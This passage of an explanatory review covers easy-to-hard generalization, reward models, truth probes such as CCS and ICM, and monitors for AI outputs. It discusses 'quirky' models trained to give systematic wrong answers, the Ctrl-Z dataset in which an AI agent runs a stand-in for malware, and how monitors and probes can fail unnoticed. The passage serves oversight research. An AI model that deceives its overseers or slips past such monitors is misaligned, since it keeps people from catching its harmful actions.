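where θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ the question's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain a large table of right and wrong answers.

Kordi and colleagues took these answers from a public leaderboard, with between 4,354 and 5,870 language models per dataset. When they used a random quarter of the language models, the order of the questions hardly changed. If every language model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as a simple count of how many language models got each one wrong.

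This measure of difficulty agrees poorly with human measures. Most correlations were below 0.3, though the correlation with the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K reached 0.49. One third-grade question, which asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, ranked in the hardest tenth of ARC. Both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong.

Kordi and colleagues divided each of six datasets into ten equal bins by difficulty. They trained a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and compared its accuracy with that of the same model before training. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

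Training helped most on bins close in difficulty to the training bin. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen2.5 14B trained on the easiest bin did well on the neighbouring bins, but the benefit dropped quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. There were exceptions, such as GSM8K, where the Qwen models showed moderate transfer between difficulty levels.

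### Why the two studies differ

Kordi and colleagues give three reasons: they measured difficulty from models' performance, used ten bins instead of two or three, and covered a wider range of tasks. They also note that Hase and colleagues had already seen transfer weaken when the gap in difficulty was large.

The two teams also measured different things. Kordi and colleagues report the gain over the untrained model but don't compare it with the gain from training on the same bin as the test questions. Suppose accuracy on hard questions is 80% without training and 81% after training on either easy or hard questions. Hase and colleagues would report that easy training recovered 100% of the gap, while Kordi and colleagues would report almost no benefit. This may be what happened on ARC, where Hase and colleagues found nearly complete recovery and Kordi and colleagues found almost no change from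 any training bin. Splitting each bin into training and test halves would allow the missing comparison, but the samples would be smaller.

The two studies also started with different kinds of models. Hase and colleagues used Llama-2-70B in their main experiments, a base model trained only to continue text, so a few examples could improve it a lot. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions.

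They then updated all the weights, which can damage abilities a model already has. Training on the reference solutions of MATH, a set of competition problems, made every model worse, so they replaced those solutions with correct ones written by language models. Some of the losses on distant bins may therefore come from this damage rather than from the difference in difficulty. In-context learning avoids the problem because it doesn't change the weights.

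For the company with the monitor, the relevant kind of difficulty depends on who supplies the labels. If staff label whatever they can judge, and human difficulty is only weakly related to model difficulty, the training set will include many questions that are hard for models, so the results of Hase and colleagues are more relevant. If the company instead keeps only the confident labels from a weaker model, it selects questions that are easy for models, and the pessimistic results become more relevant.

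### Scoring solutions to harder mathematics problems

These experiments tested whether models could answer hard questions, but a monitor only has to judge answers. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that judging transfers better from easy to hard problems than solving does. They tested this on MATH, treating difficulty levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard.

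They trained discriminative reward models, which read a problem and a proposed solution and output a score. An outcome reward model estimates whether the whole solution is correct, and a process reward model estimates whether each step is. Their best version on human-labelled steps combined training data for whole solutions with training data for individual steps.

They used the reward models to choose among many solutions to the same problem. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that give the same final answer, then chooses the answer with the highest total. One level-5 problem asks how far a robot travels in 90 seconds if it needs 2.5 hours to cover a kilometre. The wrong answer, 36 metres, appeared in 139 solutions, and the right one, 10 metres, appeared in 99. But the scores for 36 metres totalled only 11.3, compared with 23.7 for 10 metres, so weighted voting chose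 the right answer.

Reward models trained only on easy problems outperformed simple majority voting across the test set, and by a larger margin on hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5% accuracy on a test set of all five levels. Majority voting over 256 solutions from a 34-billion-parameter model trained on easy problems reached at most 46.0%. In programming, using a reward model trained on introductory problems to choose the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy on interview-level problems from 6.0% with a single solution to 10.7%.

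Sun and colleagues also used a reward model to train the solver by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs with higher rewards. The table gives accuracies in percent for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, trained on easy solutions | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| Rewards for correct answers to easy problems | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
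| Rewards for correct answers to all problems | 42.0 | 10.7 | 25.6 |
| Easy-trained reward model on all problems, plus correct answers to easy ones | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |

The last method did best without using any hard labels. But these percentages imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the model solved 41 more easy problems than the starting model and only seven more hard ones. With a second training dataset, it solved three more hard problems. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the reinforcement learning results provide little evidence about performance on hard problems.

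The table also shows why Sun and colleagues chose not to report the share of the gap recovered. Training with hard labels lowered accuracy on hard problems from 12.2% to 10.7%, while training with only easy labels raised it to 14.1%. The formula would give −127% for using only easy labels, even though that method was more accurate.

Their claim that judging transfers better than solving is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They plotted re-ranking results only for reward models trained on easy problems, with none trained on hard problems for comparison. Training on easy problems also didn't clearly hurt the solvers. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 12.2% of the hard problems after ordinary training on solutions to easy problems, and 9.9% after training on all levels.

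Re-ranking is also easier than monitoring, because it compares solutions to the same problem. If a reward model halved its scores for every solution to hard problems, weighted voting would still choose the same answers, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would start rejecting correct solutions. In a separate test on a mix of easy and hard problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the combined reward model classified 74.4% of solutions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

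### Later tests of reward models

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of judgement more directly. It contains 3,400 solutions written by language models, and experts marked the earliest wrong step in each, if there was one. A model under test has to find that step or say that every step is correct. Its F1 score here is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

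The table shows F1 scores from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), which reports results for a wider set of models on the same benchmark. The datasets range from school arithmetic to olympiad problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, process reward model with automatic labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, process reward model with human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
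| o1-mini, prompted to check each step | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The second model was trained on human labels of solutions to MATH problems. Its score falls by 18 points from MATH to Omni-MATH, while the score of o1-mini, a generative verifier from OpenAI, falls by 6.5. Omni-MATH's olympiad solutions are harder to check whatever the training data, so the 18-point fall can't be attributed to training on easier problems alone. Separating the two effects would require a reward model trained on olympiad solutions. OpenAI may have trained o1-mini on problems of any difficulty, so its result doesn't test easy-to-hard generalization.

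Zheng, Zhang and colleagues also found that a correct final answer becomes a worse sign of sound reasoning as problems get harder. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with a faulty step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. If staff label solutions to school problems by checking only the final answer, nearly all the solutions they label "correct" will also have sound reasoning. A monitor that learns to treat a correct answer as proof of sound reasoning will then approve many faulty solutions to olympiad problems. A correct final answer is thus a spurious feature for judging the reasoning, and its relation to the label changes with difficulty.

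Other follow-ups disagree about how well reward models transfer to harder questions. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats poor understanding of harder questions as a known weakness of reward models trained on simpler ones, and tries to reduce it by retrieving related questions for reference. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports strong generalization from a small model trained only on MATH, because it beat a model of similar size on both olympiad datasets. But that comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost by training on easier data.

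### Later tests of solvers

Recent studies of solvers mostly find that the difficulty of the training problems makes a modest difference. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment comparing training sets of 2,000 MATH problems, each drawn from a single difficulty level. Accuracy on a 500-problem test set was 72.4% after training on level 3, 73.0% on level 4 and 73.7% on level 5. The researchers chose level 5 for their main experiments, but the difference between levels 3 and 5 is only six or seven test problems.

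*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared difficulty levels that were much further apart, using on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own outputs. Average scores after training on GSM8K and after training on very hard problems were within two points of each other, and both were generally lower than after training on a broad mix. A company that can label only easy answers may therefore benefit from varying the difficulty within that easy range as widely as it can.

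The training method can also matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on simple planning problems and tested them on more complex ones. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the complex problems the most. The only method that didn't improve it was plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions. This may help explain the pessimistic results of Kordi and colleagues, who used only supervised fine-tuning. When the test changed a procedure's representation instead of its complexity, there was almost no transfer, and performance sometimes fell. A monitor that works on harder questions in a familiar form might therefore still fail when the form changes.

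### What these designs leave untested

All the hard test questions have answers that people could check. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of effort produces a reliable label. Building a test set also removes some of the hardest cases. For *ProcessBench*, annotators with doctoral-level mathematics needed reference solutions to work confidently, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions being checked because too few annotators agreed. A company's uncheckable answers probably resemble the discarded cases more than those that were kept.

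The models may also have seen the test questions during pretraining, which Hase et al. and Kordi et al. both say they can't rule out. This could make training on easy examples look more effective than it is, because a few easy examples might be enough to get a model to recall memorized answers to hard questions. Recall wouldn't help with a research question nobody has answered. Using test questions written after a model's training data were collected would reduce this problem.

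None of these studies includes a generative classifier, so they can't show whether one would do better. Even the models that write out their answers are discriminative in the classical sense.

The data for a direct comparison already exist. Researchers could train one language model on easy solutions with the label last and another with the label first, as in the CivilComments experiments, then test both on hard solutions. Both models should have the same architecture and assume the same share of correct answers. The researchers should compare predicted probabilities as well as accuracies, because accuracy alone would not reveal overconfidence like LDA's in the earlier Gaussian example.

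## Supervised and unsupervised probes for truth on harder questions

Probes take little computation to fit, so researchers can make this comparison on a smaller scale by fitting discriminative and generative probes to the same language model and testing both on the same hard questions. Some probes need no labels, so researchers can also compare probes fitted with labels on easy questions to probes fitted without labels.

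### How a probe reads a language model

While a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These numbers are the activations. A linear probe takes the activations φ from one layer, usually at the last token, and computes a score:

score = wᵀφ + b

The weights w define a direction in activation space, and b is an offset. The language model stays unchanged. If its activations differ consistently between true and false statements, some direction will give the true ones higher scores.

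A probe may find information that is missing from the model's written answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions. The model's activations might still show that these misconceptions are false.

With labelled statements, one can fit a probe by the methods described earlier, using φ as the input. Logistic regression gives a discriminative probe, and LDA gives a generative one. A difference-in-means probe leaves out LDA's covariance matrix, so its weights are the average activations for true statements minus those for false ones. LDA would give the same direction if the activations within each class varied equally in every direction. Difference-in-means therefore amounts to a generative classifier with a very simple model of each class.

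### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which fits a probe without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method has three steps:

1. Write each yes/no question with both answers, such as "Is 17 × 6 = 102? Yes" and "Is 17 × 6 = 102? No". The two texts form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true.
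2. Record the activations for both texts. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes the average effect of the last word.
3. Fit a probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, by minimising a loss averaged over all pairs.

If p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p₋ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for one pair is

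[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is zero when at least one probability is zero. The table shows some examples.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
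| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 every time if there were no confidence term, or by classifying every text as false if there were no consistency term. To answer a question, CCS averages p₊ and 1 − p₋, which gives a probability of 0.85 for "Yes" in the first row.

The first two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so we can't tell from the loss which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher test accuracy. In practice, one could use a few easy labels to decide.

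CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% across five language models and ten datasets with equal numbers of each label. Asking the model directly and balancing its answers gave 67.2%, and a logistic-regression probe trained with labels from the same dataset gave 83.7%. CCS therefore recovered useful information without labels, but it was 12.5 points less accurate than the supervised probe.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS kept its accuracy only on activations from the part of the network that encodes the question. On activations from the part that produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt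 rather than the false answers in it.

### Why unsupervised probes find the most prominent split

The CCS loss describes a property that truth shares with many other features. Suppose every question also mentions a professor's opinion. A probe could set p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 whenever the professor agrees with "Yes", and do the reverse otherwise. Its loss would be zero even if the professor was right only half the time. The same construction works for any yes/no property of a question. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency structure of CCS. In its experiments, unsupervised methods seemed to find whichever feature of the activations was most prominent.

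Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler unsupervised method, shows why. It takes the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Suppose truth moves the difference by +1 or −1 along one direction, and the professor's opinion moves it by +1.1 or −1.1 along another. If both features are balanced and unrelated, their variances are 1 and 1.21, so PCA picks the professor's direction and its answers are right half the time. If the opinion moved the difference by only 0.9, PCA would pick the truth direction and get every answer right.

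CCS similarly favors more widely separated features because, with weights of a fixed size, they give more extreme probabilities and therefore a lower confidence loss. In the same example, with a weight vector of length 4 and each feature's effect split evenly between the two texts, the loss is about 0.014 for truth and 0.010 for the professor's opinion.

The subtraction step in CCS removes only the difference between the final "Yes" and "No" in a contrast pair. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) describe this as the most salient difference within the pair and note that the next most salient one need not be knowledge. Their method groups similar contrast pairs and subtracts the averages within each group, which should also remove features that differ between groups.

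The professor's opinion in this example doesn't predict the label even in the training data, so it isn't a spurious feature in the sense used so far. Logistic regression would learn to ignore it given enough labelled examples, but an unsupervised method has no labels to show that it is irrelevant. The Gaussian mixture in the theory section similarly relied on the clusters in the data corresponding to the labels.

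### Quirky language models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested both kinds of probe on harder questions. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68. They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of 12 datasets and eight base models with up to 12 billion parameters.

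Each dataset had its own measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in an addition problem. The easiest quarter of the questions counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. In the main test, Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt, which the model had been trained to answer wrongly.

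AUROC here measures how well a probe ranks true items above false ones. A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels had an average AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts had 0.87. The table gives the share of this gap that each method recovered on Bob's hard questions. "Top principal component" is the PCA method described above.

| Probe | Kind | Fitted to easy questions | Fitted to all questions |
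|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Discriminative | 68% | – |
| Difference-in-means | Generative | 69% | – |
| LDA | Generative | 60% | – |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Discriminative | 75% | – |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | Generative | 72% | – |
| CCS | Unsupervised | 54% | 15% |
| Top principal component | Unsupervised | 54% | 36% |

Training on labels for easy questions clearly worked better than training without labels. The best supervised probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, while CCS fitted to all questions reached only about 0.58. CCS did poorly even though it could use the hard questions directly, which is the main advantage of an unsupervised method, and even though Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to choose which end of each direction meant "true".

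The paper doesn't establish why the extra data hurt. One possible reason is that truth is less prominent in activations for hard questions, where the model is less confident in the answer. Mixing the two names could also have split the activations in a way unrelated to truth.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that these probes pick up prominent features instead of truth. With Mistral 7B, a small open model, they phrased each question in one of many styles. The share recovered by CCS fitted to easy questions fell from 67% to about zero, and that of the top principal component fell from 59% to 6%. Logistic regression's share rose from 63% to 70%. When every prompt ended with the same question about factual correctness, the shares for CCS and the top principal component rose back to 52% and 64%.

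The evidence on discriminative versus generative probes is much less clear. Logistic regression and difference-in-means differed by only one to three points in the main test. LDA did worst of the supervised probes, possibly because it must estimate a covariance matrix with thousands of rows from at most 4,000 examples. When the test questions were harder but still had Alice in the prompt, difference-in-means transferred better than the standard linear classifiers. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so these results don't measure overconfidence like LDA's in the Gaussian example.

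Mallen and colleagues suggest that difference-in-means may transfer well because it finds directions that affect the model's output, and causal features should be more stable under shift. Changing activations along these directions affected the output much more than changing them along the directions found by logistic regression or LDA. They also report that *The Geometry of Truth* (Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, 2023) found difference-in-means to be more robust to distribution shifts than other probes. Marks and Tegmark studied datasets of true and false statements on different topics, which allowed tests of transfer between datasets.

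The choice of layer also matters, because probes on late layers sometimes reproduced Bob's wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe, tested on questions like those it was trained on, had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. CCS and the top principal component rarely reproduced Bob's answers, and their accuracy on easy questions predicted their accuracy on hard ones well. Supervised probes were more accurate on average, but their accuracy on easy questions was a less reliable predictor of their accuracy on hard ones.

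Mallen and colleagues also built a density model by fitting a Gaussian to the outputs of probes from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions whose outputs lay far from it. Using logistic-regression probes on contrast pairs, this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. As with the density models described earlier, a threshold set on easy questions might flag many hard ones that the model answers truthfully.

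These models were small by current standards, and their errors followed simple rules. According to Canavan and colleagues, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao and colleagues, 2025) later showed that supervised probes can generalize from simple statements to harder multiple-choice questions.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which uses a language model's predictions instead of fitting a probe to its activations. ICM looks for a set of true/false labels that are mutually predictable and logically consistent.

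Labels are mutually predictable if the language model can predict each one from the other labelled examples. Suppose the model sees two of three maths solutions with their proposed labels and predicts the label of the third. If it does this for each solution in turn and gives the proposed labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the natural logarithms of these probabilities sum to −0.43. For arbitrary labels that the model predicts with probability 0.5, the sum is −2.08, so the first set is more predictable.

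Requiring labels to be logically consistent rules out contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. One can then train a language model on the resulting labels as if people had supplied them.

*Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) reports that training on ICM labels was competitive with training on human labels for identifying common misconceptions, checking maths solutions and judging the helpfulness of answers. Training on ICM labels did significantly better than human supervision at inferring a writer's gender, with the writer's self-reported gender as the correct answer.

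They also used ICM to train a reward model, then used that reward model to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's assistants. Another reward model scored this assistant about the same on average as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on maths and code. This is a demanding practical test, but the score comes from a model and doesn't directly measure whether the assistant's answers are true.

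ICM has a limitation similar to that of CCS. Wen and colleagues point out that ICM can't find a concept that isn't salient to the language model. For example, it does no better than chance at discovering someone's unusual preference for poems about the sun. ICM also has trouble with long inputs, because it needs many examples in one prompt.

A simpler method, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, repeatedly asks a language model to label examples and includes its previous labels in the next prompt. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared simple methods like this with ICM in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. Canavan and colleagues cite their finding that bootstrapping produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute, and used bootstrapping instead of ICM in their own tests.

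### Features more prominent than truth

Canavan and colleagues compared methods that use easy labels, no labels, or both, under three conditions that many earlier tests had avoided. Most experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open language model, and some used the 70-billion-parameter version. The models judged statements without writing out any reasoning.

Their easy-trained probe learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Adding other easy datasets made little difference in a preliminary test. Going from number comparisons to the hard questions is a much bigger change of task than in Mallen and colleagues' experiments, where the easy and hard questions came from the same dataset. A company with labelled easy answers from the same AI system might therefore get better results than this probe did.

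In the first experiment, the language model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The prompt mentioned that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model. Cluster-norm, tested with CCS and PCA, brought no appreciable improvement.

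They also used datasets in which the competing feature was already present. LIAR contains political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. With a prompt about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. With a prompt about factual correctness, nearly every method's answers still matched the political labels better. On CivilComments, most methods' answers tended to follow toxicity even when the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit.

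The easy-trained probe failed both of these tests, so having labels was not enough. Statements about numbers presumably don't vary in political leaning, so their labels can't rule out a direction that also responds to politics. Labels from a few political statements would provide the missing information, but someone would first have to suspect that politics is the problem.

### Unbalanced training data

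CCS is designed for data with equal numbers of true and false claims. In the earlier PCA example, truth moved the difference between activations by +1 or −1. If a share q of the training claims is true, the variance due to truth after subtracting the averages is 4q(1 − q). This is 1 for balanced data but only about 0.04 when 99% of the claims are true, so many other features could vary more. If every claim is true, the variance is zero, because subtracting the averages removes the effect of truth along with that of the last word. Canavan and colleagues give a similar argument for why imbalance should hurt.

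The results on GSM8K only partly matched the prediction that CCS and PCA would fail when the training solutions were all correct or all incorrect. Both methods did much worse than on balanced data when all the solutions were correct, but about as well or better when all were incorrect. This may be because incorrect solutions vary more in how wrong they appear to the model, which would leave some variation related to truth after the averages are removed.

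The other test used Ctrl-Z, a collection of command sequences written by an AI agent. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloads and runs a harmless stand-in for malware. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on data that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, then measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, the easy-trained probe on Llama 3.1 70B was the only method with an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87, the best result in the experiment, and the balance of the Ctrl-Z data could not affect it because it was trained only on the number statements. On the smaller model, the same probe scored 0.67, while CCS and possibly other methods could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

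If the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of safe sequences catches about 48% of malicious ones at an AUROC of 0.87, about 24% at 0.75, and about 15% at 0.67.

Unsupervised methods did poorly on Ctrl-Z even with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), a post about the same experiments, Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to salient features such as length. An unsupervised method could classify sequences by length, but this would not help it find malicious commands because safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths overall.

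The dataset also contains a possible shortcut, because a weaker language model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A method could therefore gain accuracy by recognising the weaker model's style.

### Questions without a knowable answer

The third condition concerned questions that the language model can't answer decisively. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about gun rights, which have no objectively correct label. A good method should score correct solutions high, incorrect solutions low, and political opinions in between.

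They measured this with relative confidence:

½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_M − μ_P)²]

Here Var(M) and μ_M are the variance and mean of the scores for the maths solutions, and Var(P) and μ_P are those for the political opinions. If the two sets of scores have the same mean but the maths scores have a variance of 4 and the political scores 0.25, relative confidence is 94%. If the two sets have identical distributions, it is 50%. If both have a variance of 4 but their means are 6 apart, it falls to 15%, because the scores mostly show which dataset an item came from.

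This experiment used Llama 3.1 70B. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but every method that used only easy labels, no labels or a combination of the two had a relative confidence below 60%. CCS separated maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting did well on maths but treated political opinions like factual claims and classified all the liberal ones as correct. A probe trained with the correct maths labels and a target of 0.5 for opinions did well, so the activations contained the information needed.

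Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial. Maths is unusually easy to distinguish from politics, whereas a company's unanswerable questions might look much more like its answerable ones. A method would then be less likely to separate the two by topic, but it might still be overconfident on both.

### Ensembles and the combined loss

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to improve on these results. One was to train a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on unlabelled hard examples and the usual supervised loss on labelled easy examples. They hoped to find the salient features from the hard examples and use the easy labels to rule out the irrelevant ones.

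The other was to combine 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or principal components, in case at least one followed the truth. In one version, each probe got a vote, which was reversed if the probe disagreed with the ensemble built so far on more than half the examples. In the other, probes that did better on the easy labels got more weight.

The second and third columns of the table give the labels that the methods' answers matched best when the prompt asked for something else. The last column gives AUROC on Ctrl-Z when 99% or 100% of the training data was safe.

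| Method | Asked for factual correctness | Asked for sexual explicitness | Malicious commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal | At most 0.75 |
| Top principal component | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal | At most 0.75 |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Political leaning | Sexual explicitness, as asked | At most 0.75 |
| Easy-trained probe | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal | 0.87 (70B), 0.67 (8B) |
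| Combined loss | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal | At most 0.75 |
| Ensembles of random probes | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal | At most 0.75 |
| Ensembles of principal components | Factual correctness, as asked | Toxicity, or about equal | At most 0.75 |

Ensembles of principal components avoided the political split on LIAR but not the toxicity split on CivilComments, while bootstrapped prompting avoided the toxicity split but not the political one. The combined loss avoided neither. Canavan and colleagues conclude that the new methods sometimes help, but that no technique works reliably across the three conditions.

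The weighting formula may limit how much easy labels can help an ensemble. Each probe's weight is proportional to exp((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1), where AUROC is measured on the easy labels. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance, but if the other 255 probes are all at chance, it gets only about 18% of the total weight. Probes whose scores vary more also have more influence, although rescaling all the scores to the same variance made the results worse in a test with the professor's opinion.

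The study tested only some ways to use easy or missing labels. It didn't fine-tune any language models, so it didn't test the full procedure used by Wen and colleagues. Rebalancing the training data with rough labels from a weak classifier might also help, though those labels could follow a salient feature too.

### Why failures can go unnoticed

Without labels for the hard questions, the company could see that a probe has a low CCS loss and makes confident predictions, but a probe that follows a professor's opinion can have an equally low loss. Agreement among several trained probes wouldn't show that they track the truth either, since all of them may have found the same prominent feature.

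Good results on a standard benchmark can add to the false confidence, because a method may do well on unmodified GSM8K and then fail when an irrelevant opinion appears in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method stopped tracking the truth, its users might learn of this only after a catastrophic failure.

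Easy labels make some checks possible. For example, the company could add a professor's opinion at random to easy answers and see whether the probe's predictions change. If they do, its predictions depend at least partly on the opinion. This check works only for features that someone has thought to test. A probe that passes it on easy answers could also still follow the opinion on hard ones, where the model may be less confident about what is true.

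## Proposals for monitoring the outputs of AI systems

A probe that ranks answers well can still make a poor monitor, because the outputs a monitor should catch may be very rare. Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad outputs and 1% of the good ones. The monitor then raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are bad, is only about 8%.

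If a distribution shift doubles the false alarm rate to 2%, the monitor produces 19,980 false alarms and its precision falls to about 4%. It still flags 900 bad outputs, but staff may not have time to review everything it flags. If they review 11,000 of the 20,880 flagged outputs, chosen at random, they will find about 474 of the bad ones.

Raising the monitor's threshold works better. Suppose the scores of good and bad outputs follow bell curves of equal width, and the shift has moved only the good outputs' scores. The threshold that brings false alarms back to 1% then still catches 84% of the bad outputs. Staff can find this threshold without labels because nearly all outputs are good, so the share flagged is almost the same as the false alarm rate. But the same adjustment would hide a real increase in bad outputs.

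Of the probes trained on easy examples, the one that did best on malicious commands would catch about 48% of those commands at a false alarm rate of 5%. If 1 output in 1,000 were bad, just under 1% of the outputs it flagged would be bad.

The proposals below differ in what they model and in the labels they need.

| Proposal | What it models | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative monitor | Probability that an output is bad | Outputs that staff can judge confidently |
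| Generative verifier | Probability of a verdict, usually after written reasoning | The same, plus examples of reasoning |
| Deep Verifier Network | p(x\|y) for the label that another classifier chose | The classifier's own kind of training data |
| Scientist AI | Probability that a statement is true | No verdicts on outputs, but a record of which statements are observations and which are claims |
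| Consistency training | Labels that a language model can predict from one another | None |

### Discriminative monitors after deployment

The simplest option is to train a discriminative monitor on the outputs that staff can label and run it on the rest. The monitor has to extrapolate to harder outputs, and its scores may not show when it starts to fail. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested whether software can detect a change in a classifier's inputs from its scores alone. The study used four classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless. Two are small networks with 86 million parameters, and the other two are language models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and ShieldGemma (9 billion).

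The detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. It finds the threshold at which the share of prompts scoring higher differs most between the two sets, and raises an alarm if that difference is too large. For example, if 10% of the earlier scores and 40% of the latest ones are above 0.5, the largest difference is at least 30 percentage points.

In 86.8% of 800 runs, the detector raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With the shorter window, detection took about 40 prompts on average. But the shift was drastic, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The result therefore shows that the detector can detect a large change in scores, but does not show that it can detect a loss of accuracy.

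Smaller changes are harder to detect. In a simulation that changed only some of the prompts, 20% of them had to change before the detector raised an alarm four times out of five. A method that adds up small deviations over time needed only 4% to change, but took about 930 prompts. An increase in bad outputs from 1 to 2 in 1,000 is a change of 0.1 percentage points, far below either figure.

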